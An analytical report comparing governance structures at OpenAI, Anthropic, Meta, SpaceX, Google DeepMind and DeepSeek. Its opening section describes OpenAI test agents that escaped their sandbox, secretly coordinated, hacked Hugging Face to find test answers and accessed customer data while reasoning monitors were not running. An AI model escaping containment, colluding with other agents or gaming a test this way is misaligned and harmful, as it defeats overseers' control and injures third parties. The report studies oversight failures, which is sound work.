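In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, running them as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, which they should have been unable to do, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

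Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's reports and press coverage to reconstruct the warnings that came before the attack. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its models were behind the attack until about a week had passed and Hugging Face had made it public.

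This was the hardest test so far of the Foundation's control. The SSC's best-known power, to stop a release, was no help because nobody was about to release the models. Its remit also covers development, so it could presumably have stopped the tests, and in June this would have cost far less than delaying a launch. The committee only needed to know that something was wrong, and would not have had to defy investors. Only employees knew, and they decided to continue the tests.

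OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. The public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes, whether it had reviewed the plans for containing the agents, or whether anyone consulted it before testing resumed on July 7. Different members might do better if the committee knew about the escapes and let the tests continue, since its judgment would then be at fault. If it did not know, even ideal members would have failed to stop the tests, and the committee needs staff and a rule about which incidents must be reported to it.

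Few boards would expect to hear about a crashed server, so it may be fairer to judge the committee on whether it had checked that OpenAI properly supervised its most dangerous tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run" on those tests. A part-time committee could have discovered this months earlier by asking one question.

Afterwards OpenAI tightened its test environments and added monitoring. In August it also paused part of its training and testing because its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI accepted a delay for the sake of safety, and the coalition gives it some credit for the pause but doesn't mention the SSC playing any part.

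Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during testing, so nonprofit control can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI. The coalition considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because the company noticed the problem early and failed to fix it.

### Has OpenAI kept to the conditions?

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as kept, eight as presumably kept, one as only partly kept and three as potentially broken, and could not yet judge the other three. The public would see much the same whether the Foundation was keeping all eight of the "presumably kept" commitments or few of them.

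The most serious of the "potentially broken" ratings concerns the mission-only rule. The coalition doubts that the PBC puts safety first in practice because of the Hugging Face incident. But the charter does contain the rule, as promised, and a badly supervised test doesn't show that directors were thinking about shareholders. Haste or incompetence would explain it equally well. The reviewers also aren't neutral. Tyler Whitmer, one of the five people who signed the review, is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI, its Foundation and four other AI developers.

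Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. That was a bad sign, but probably not a breach of the conditions, which protect the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The coalition rated that commitment as kept.

The annual report could answer many of these questions. The duty to publish it comes from the 2025 conditions, not from Delaware's PBC law. The coalition wanted the report to describe each use of the SSC's powers, the committee's staff, and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. It may argue that "at least annually" allows some flexibility in timing, but this is one of the few conditions that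 an outsider can check without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They could supply some of the expertise the SSC seems to lack, provided their findings reach the committee directly.

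### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI the same day, naming both the Foundation and the PBC. Just over a year earlier, he had announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure that safety was a priority. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

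OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings required by the 2025 conditions did not give the state the information it wanted.

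The two laws cited at the top of the complaint cover unfair competition and public nuisance and could be used against any company, unlike the charity laws behind the 2025 agreement. The complaint's introduction treats the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and doesn't mention the SSC. So a court may decide whether OpenAI's testing was unlawful without deciding whether the Foundation did its job. Suing this way is practical because a prosecutor can show that agents attacked a company more easily than that directors had the wrong motives.

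Fines are unlikely to matter much. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, while investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of users misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, which would bind OpenAI regardless of who sat on its boards.

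### Would the Foundation's powers survive a listing?

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing and said it had not decided on the timing. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

The Foundation's powers should survive a listing unless the Foundation gives them up. The California Attorney General's agreement ties the power to appoint directors to the Class N stock, whether or not the PBC's other shares trade on an exchange. The PBC can't weaken that stock without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation can't consent to a material cut in its rights without notifying the attorney general. The SSC's approval right is a little less secure because it rests on a separate contract that the public hasn't seen. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to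 the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how much notice it must give.

The weak point is that the Foundation's board alone decides whether to keep the Class N stock, and nine of its eleven members also run the company that would sell shares to investors. Investors might ask for a more conventional structure, but Anthropic listed with its trust still electing most of its board, which suggests they wouldn't insist.

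A listing would also let a shareholder with $2 million of stock sue over how the directors balance their duties, and it would give large funds a vote on removing directors. OpenAI would have to publish its charter and perhaps the SSC contract, which could reveal how much the committee can block.

A coalition letter publicised by the Economic Security Project asks Bonta to examine, before the listing, whether the Foundation is independent enough to protect its assets. This timing makes sense because OpenAI currently has a strong reason to settle any doubts about its structure, and changing the terms would be harder after thousands of new shareholders had bought in.

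## Control shared by a trust and the founders: Anthropic

Anthropic has already listed on the stock market, which OpenAI is preparing to do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale at $83 each. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale to business partners.

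The investors who paid this money received very little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by seven of the founders elects the other three and decides most other shareholder votes. OpenAI has one nonprofit at the top, whereas Anthropic divides power between trustees who can't profit from the company and founders who have already made billions from it. This division's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on which group wins when they disagree.

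### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of common stock, only two of which carry a claim on profits. The "general vote" in the table covers most matters shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
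|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
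| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

OpenAI's Class N stock lets the Foundation appoint directors, whereas Anthropic's Class N gives its holders a financial stake but almost no say. An Anthropic Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers' new votes would dilute those of other Class A holders, because the class's total share of the vote stays at 49.9%.

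For the same reason, Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening the founders' power. The founder of Larkspur AI, the invented company with ten-vote shares, would lose control after selling enough of them. Anthropic's founders, Lichtenberg points out, could each give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. This matters in practice because each has pledged to give away 80%.

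Founder control also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements, including that a majority of directors be independent. The exemption won't matter much as long as the trust fills its four seats with independent people.

### How the trust chooses directors

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the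 US government on national security, joined in October.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus expressly denies Anthropic's trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise, and they can elect and remove directors. If they thought a new model needed another month of testing, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the delay itself.

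According to Zinner, appointments to one of the trust's four board seats need an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. The approval is harmless if it only checks a candidate's qualifications, but an approver who sides with the executives could keep the fourth seat empty by rejecting every candidate.

The trust's fourth seat has already sat empty for months. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, but it seems to have had four in office for only a few weeks. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on April 14, and Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed who had elected each director. The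 trust's three directors at that point were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, as loops inferred by elimination, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others for about five months, although the trust was supposed to choose most of the board. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, generally broke ties. There is no sign that the board ever split between those two groups. But the trust exists for such disagreements, and leaving the seat empty removed its majority without anyone having to challenge it.

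The listing also changed who elects the director for the seat Razavi held. Investors with preferred stock used to elect that director. The seat is now filled by the general vote, so the founders' company controls it.

### The founders' share

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, so any four can decide, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member.

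Anthropic justifies the share by saying in its filing that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). The rules on disagreement and departure mostly follow from this claim about seven particular people.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of Class F votes also go in favour, and the proposal gets 70% of the total. The other shareholders then in effect decide. This will seldom happen while all seven founders remain, because one side always has at least four votes when all seven vote yes or no. A deadlock would require an abstention, or a departure that left an even number of founders.

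The share lapses once the number of the seven founders in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days. It can therefore outlast the departure of four founders. If the remaining three still decided by simple majority, two people would control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. After the share lapses, Class A holders decide the general vote, which fills three board seats. The trust would continue to fill the other four because its Class T share has no expiry date.

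The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their financial stakes. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic. If holding back a risky model for six months reduced the company's value by $2 billion, he would lose about $40 million on paper. He could easily afford that, since his shares are worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Like Larkspur's founder, he would also bear little of the loss if a release went badly wrong.

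### A shareholder proposal

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its safety test results before every release. If every Class A shareholder votes in favour and the founders' company votes against, the proposal gets 49.9% of the vote and fails.

In practice the proposal would fail by more, because the founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, these shares make up roughly a tenth of the whole company. They are a larger fraction of Class A, about a seventh, because Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Class N. If the founders also voted these shares against the proposal, it would get about 43% of the vote. Anthropic's prospectus warns Class A buyers that they generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

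The proposal would pass if the founders were deadlocked, since their Class F share would then be voted in line with everyone else's. But it might change little, because shareholders of a Delaware company can usually only recommend how directors should run the business, and the directors could ignore the recommendation.

A fund that proposed cutting Anthropic's safety testing budget would lose by the same margin, so ordinary shareholders can't make the company strengthen or weaken its safety work without the founders' support.

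### Electing a full board

If all seven board seats were open, the trust would elect four directors, subject to the extra approval for one of them, and the founders' company would elect three. Public shareholders can vote on those three seats but can't change the result unless the founders are deadlocked. If the trust also elects directors by majority vote, three trustees and four founders could pick the entire board of a company worth over $1 trillion.

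If they act together, the trust-elected directors have more power on paper than the founders. They would win any board vote by four to three, so they could delay a release or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders' 50.1% would not stop them, because the general vote does not fill those four seats.

However, the trust can't count on its directors to vote together. They owe the trustees no duty to do so, and they are free to agree with the executives, whose case they will hear far more often than the trust's. A trustee who disagreed with a director could vote to remove that director, but the model might already have been released by then.

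### Removing the trust's powers

The founders can't abolish the trust with their 50.1% alone, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting them overrule it together with the employees. In September, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a planned class of employee stock that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Together, the two accounts suggest that employees, through their Class E shares, decide the outcome when the founders want to change the trust's powers and the trustees refuse.

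Anthropic used to describe a different way of overruling the trust, in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The charter in force in early October contained no such provision. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes of stock agreed. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and called on Anthropic to publish it. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have limited which directors the trust could choose.

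The Class F share weakens the protection that a supermajority rule offers. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the trust's powers took a fraction *t* of the general vote. The founders start with 0.501 of that vote, so they would also need (*t* − 0.501) / 0.499 of the Class A votes. A two-thirds requirement would mean winning only 33% of Class A, and the founders already own about two fifths of that 33%. Even an 85% requirement would mean winning 70% of Class A, which is demanding but not impossible.

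A separate employee vote is a better safeguard in this respect, because Class F shares don't count in it and the co-founders can't hold Class E. Stokel-Walker (2026) says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

How much the employees would protect the trust depends on the cause of the dispute. They might well defend trustees who were trying to stop executives from releasing an obviously dangerous model, but they would be less likely to defend those who had just dismissed a popular chief executive. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the staff had no vote and had to threaten to quit. If Anthropic's trust-elected directors fired Amodei, he might still be one of the seven people behind the Class F share, and his supporters on the staff would have a legal way to help take away the trust's powers.

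### The case that this protects the mission

Most clearly, the arrangement prevents anyone from taking over Anthropic by buying its shares. The takeover in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift would fail because a bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every contested general vote. Even after the founders' share lapsed, the bidder could elect only three of the seven directors. The directors therefore have much less reason to abandon the company's principles in advance to fend off a bid.

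Sharing control between the trust and the founders may also offset the weaknesses of each. The trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, but they spend little time inside the company. The founders understand the models better than almost anyone, but their wealth depends on those models. The trust could choose directors who would restrain the founders if they became reckless, and the founders and staff could overrule the trustees if they did something rash. Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who answer to nobody applies less strongly here than to a trust that no one could remove, and the people who can remove this one are not outside investors.

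The arrangement can also outlast its founders, unlike founder control at most companies. Under the pre-listing charter, the trust had a right to advance notice of some major events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. This notice gave the trustees time to act through their directors, but the right would not have covered a routine decision to release a model.

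### The case that the trust is weak

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely. On this view, the trust has power only when the founders agree with it or the staff side with it against them, which is when it is least needed. To matter, the trust would have to prevail when the founders and most of the staff wanted to develop AI faster, perhaps because they all held shares or sincerely believed that a worse company would otherwise get ahead.

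This criticism goes a little too far, because an override that is possible isn't necessarily easy. The founders might not want the public embarrassment of stripping a safety body of its powers, and asking thousands of employees to vote on it would make it impossible to do quietly. But trustees who know they can be overruled will probably be careful about when they object, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether their restraint comes from prudence or weakness.

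Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four current trustees cover the last three well, but none has made a career in AI safety. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, did have such a career, but he left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

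Neither the trustees nor the directors they have chosen are AI safety specialists. The trustees may not need to be, because their main job is to choose directors, and someone who has run a central bank may be better at that than a machine learning researcher. Stubbs can presumably read a technical report critically. Among the directors, Narasimhan has relevant experience, because drug companies routinely delay products for safety tests, but the Amodeis still know the most about AI. Directors who must rely on the chief executive to explain a danger will find it hard to overrule him about it. One or two trustees or directors with a background in testing models would help, and the trust could appoint them to its empty seats without changing any rules.

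It also isn't clear that the board decides on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. The board can take over a decision at any time, but only if it knows there is one to make. A trust that acts only by choosing directors is a step further than OpenAI's committee from early warnings like those before the Hugging Face attack.

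Frazier calls choosing five trustees for such a consequential role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors have chosen all the later ones. Frazier thinks this could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both may be true, because people who share the founders' outlook are likely to care about the mission and to accept the founders' account of what it requires.

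Finally, shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to buy the next issue of shares, and Anthropic may need that money to pay for computing. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The listing raised more than enough to cover that first year. After that, Anthropic must earn the money or raise more, and a long delay to an important model would make both harder.

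### The dispute with the defence department

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei argued publicly that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

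President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

The contract was worth up to $200 million, but the sanctions put much more revenue at risk because they could drive away military contractors and other customers who wanted to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Any such loss is hard to see in its results, since Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. The executives could not have known in February that revenue would grow this much, so their refusal still shows that they were willing to accept a serious financial risk.

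Anthropic sued, and on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic challenged the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it during the case. The California ruling concerned the government's conduct, not how Anthropic had reached its decision or who inside the company had supported it.

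There appears to be no public evidence that the trust played a part in the refusal, which Amodei announced and defended. The trust had only just gained the right to elect a fourth director, and Narasimhan did not join until April, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others in February. The Class F share, the other power that now defines Anthropic's structure, did not exist until the listing in November. The executives therefore deserve most of the credit or blame for the decision.

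The structure may still have helped out of public view. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors legal cover, and the trust's directors may have encouraged Amodei in private. Board minutes could settle this by showing whether the directors voted and whether anyone argued for accepting the department's terms.

The dispute would have tested the trust much harder if the founders had wanted to sign and the trustees had objected. Under the present rules, the trustees would have needed four directors willing to overrule the chief executive, and would probably have had only days to find them. If the trustees had succeeded, the founders could have asked the employees to help them take away the trust's powers.

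## Control by a founder or a parent company: Meta, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and others

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each have founder control, meaning that one founder holds enough votes to choose most of the directors, whatever the other shareholders want. At Anthropic, by contrast, Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three other founders to decide how the founders' joint 50.1% of the votes is cast.

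Google controls Google DeepMind as its parent company. It funds the lab and can appoint or remove its head, whereas a founder who controls a company through shares keeps that power for as long as they keep the shares.

The Future of Life Institute describes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic at length but lists Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek simply as for-profit companies. None of them has a trust or a nonprofit above it, so it is fairly easy to work out who could hold back a model and who could replace that person:

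| Developer | Who could stop a release | Who could remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, or the board if it overruled him | The board, but Zuckerberg could then replace the board |
| SpaceX's AI business | Musk | Only Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it, or Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Pichai could remove Kavukcuoglu; the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, could remove Pichai |
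| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | Probably nobody inside the company |

### Meta

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he held 60.8% of the votes as of April 1, 2026. He owned about 342 million of the company's 2.54 billion shares, or roughly 13.5% of its value. He could sell almost a third of his shares and keep a majority of the votes, assuming the shares he sold became ordinary shares with one vote each. He would need about 231 million shares, or one eleventh of the total, to keep that majority.

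Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta. He takes a salary of $1 a year and receives no new stock, so his financial interest in the company is almost entirely the value of his existing shares. If holding back a risky model cost Meta $2 billion, he would lose about $270 million on paper.

Meta counts its other eleven directors as independent. An audit and privacy committee oversees AI data practices and product compliance, and a risk and strategy committee covers broader strategic risks. Legally, the directors could order a delay or dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But every board seat is up for election each year, so he could vote out any director who opposed him.

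#### How outside shareholders voted on AI

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals. In one, the National Legal and Policy Center requested a yearly report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to build AI, including risks to public welfare. Meta's board opposed the report as unnecessary, saying the company already reviewed such risks and a board committee oversaw them. Another proposal concerned data protection and AI chatbots.

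Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Meta AGM Results*, took the official results and recalculated them without Zuckerberg's shares, on the assumption that he had voted against every shareholder proposal:

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
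| End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |

These figures imply that Zuckerberg held about 69% of the votes cast on the proposals. That is more than his 60.8% of all votes because many other shareholders didn't vote. Even if every other shareholder who voted had supported a proposal, it would have received only about 31%.

Zuckerberg's control explains why the last three proposals in the table failed, but not why the two about AI did. Outside shareholders voted heavily for more shareholder power but rejected the AI data report by about two to one. Some may have believed the board's assurances or thought a report would achieve little. The two AI proposals were also more about data protection than dangerous abilities, so the results are weak evidence of how the same investors would react to a plan to delay a model. Still, they give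 little reason to think that ending Zuckerberg's control would make Meta more cautious about AI.

Zuckerberg's votes also protect other directors. John Elkann, who missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025, kept his seat with 44.6% of the outside vote, by Mr. CorpGov's calculation. A director in that position owes the seat to Zuckerberg, which doesn't make it easier to tell him that a launch is too dangerous.

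### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. It was then a benefit corporation for thirteen months, with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment", but dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it.

xAI's status as a benefit corporation ended so quietly that the Future of Life Institute still listed it fourteen months later, in July 2025. The Institute grades AI companies on safety, and if it could miss the change for that long, the status can't have done much to hold xAI to account. A benefit corporation's duties last only as long as the shareholders who control the vote want to keep them. One founder controlled xAI, and he didn't need the consent of any body like the OpenAI Foundation.

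Musk then combined three of his companies. xAI bought the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus dated June 3, 2026, treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. xAI now has a parent company, but Musk has the final say in both.

#### Musk's votes

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with two classes of shares, one with one vote per share and the other with ten. Musk has about 82% of the votes and is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman (AFP, *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*, 2026). Fortune (2026) put his share of the equity at 42% shortly before the listing. At that share, if a delay cost SpaceX $2 billion, he would bear about $840 million of it, a much larger portion than Zuckerberg would bear at Meta.

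His control is also harder to lose than Zuckerberg's. The high-vote Class B shares alone elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, so Musk can choose that majority for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however many ordinary shares SpaceX issues. Only Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, according to a passage of the filing quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, recommends that such voting power expire seven to fifteen years after a listing. At SpaceX it has no expiry date, according to the National Law Review.

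Outside shareholders at SpaceX will also struggle to put AI safety to a vote. At Meta, a private investor, John Chevedden, got a proposal about executive pay onto the 2026 ballot. At SpaceX, however, a shareholder or group can make a proposal only if it has held 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for six months. It must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk have about 18% between them, so a proposer would have to ask Musk for his support.

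Shareholders also face obstacles to suing. SpaceX requires them to bring most disputes individually or on the company's behalf, in a Texas business court without a jury. Under Texas law, anyone who accuses a director of breaching a duty generally has to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. The Texas law on shareholder proposals currently applies, though SpaceX expects it to be challenged in court eventually.

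Three large pension investors objected beforehand. In a letter of May 13, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California Public Employees' Retirement System listed six concerns, including the permanent high-vote shares and Musk's other companies, according to The Texas Lawbook. Three weeks later, the draft prospectus still contained the high-vote shares and the limits on lawsuits. The investors were worried about shareholders' rights, not dangerous models, but they had far more money and expertise than most people who might ask SpaceX to slow down.

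### Google DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Ten people familiar with Demis Hassabis's career there told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders tried to protect the laboratory from corporate interference. For several years Hassabis tried to spin it off, or at least run it independently. The founders suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

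Google refused the founders' request for independence. It was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from the research. According to Fudzilla, Hassabis told staff in the spring of 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders were in a weak position to negotiate for independence because they had already sold the company to Google. They had little to offer in return except a promise not to quit. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, created their nonprofit before they took money from investors, so the investors had to accept it or not invest.

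DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers said DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

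Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He was talking about scientific discovery, but he evidently thought a company like Google had less room for such decisions. Google will still invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing.

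#### Who reviews DeepMind's models

Google DeepMind has described two internal bodies that review its work. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks. It isn't clear whether the reorganisation in August changed either council. Their members know far more about AI than most outside directors. But Google employs them, and Pichai could presumably overrule them, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can't lawfully overrule its Safety and Security Committee.

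Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes through high-vote shares, so they could replace that board if they agreed. Control by a parent company can therefore be indirect control by the parent's founders. Page and Brin have left Pichai in charge for years, but his position still differs from Musk's because they could have him dismissed, while no one but Musk can remove Musk.

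#### A pledge that the parent could withdraw

In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025, without needing approval from any trustee or outside committee.

In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the US defence department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to enlist Dean's help. He resigned in June.

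Google may have believed that it could do more good by working with the military than by refusing. The case still shows how a parent company can override a laboratory's own researchers on a question about harm. DeepMind might have refused if its founders had won independence from Google, but that is far from certain, because OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, and xAI, which its founder controls, signed similar deals. All three developers accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected.

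By August 2026, DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro had also missed several release dates. According to Nolan, three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding abilities, so they don't appear to be evidence of careful governance.

### DeepSeek

Chinese developers have similar kinds of owners. Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, is part of the technology group Alibaba. DeepSeek is closer to Meta or SpaceX, which are controlled by their founders. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and in early 2025 he controlled both.

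This gave Liang unusual freedom, because DeepSeek could pay for research without persuading venture capital firms that it would soon make a profit. In principle he could have used this freedom to keep a dangerous model private, but DeepSeek became famous for letting anyone download its models. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, even if someone later finds a danger in it. Nobody inside the company seems to have had the power to overrule Liang, though the Chinese government presumably could.

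### Relying on one person

A controlling founder can accept a loss for safety without persuading anyone. Zuckerberg could delay a model, and no bidder or unhappy fund could take the company from him over it. Meta's board defends the dual-class structure because it lets the company focus on the long term, which should help safety when a model's benefits come immediately and its harms come later. The same freedom lets him spend heavily on what Meta calls "personal superintelligence" even when investors would prefer him to stop.

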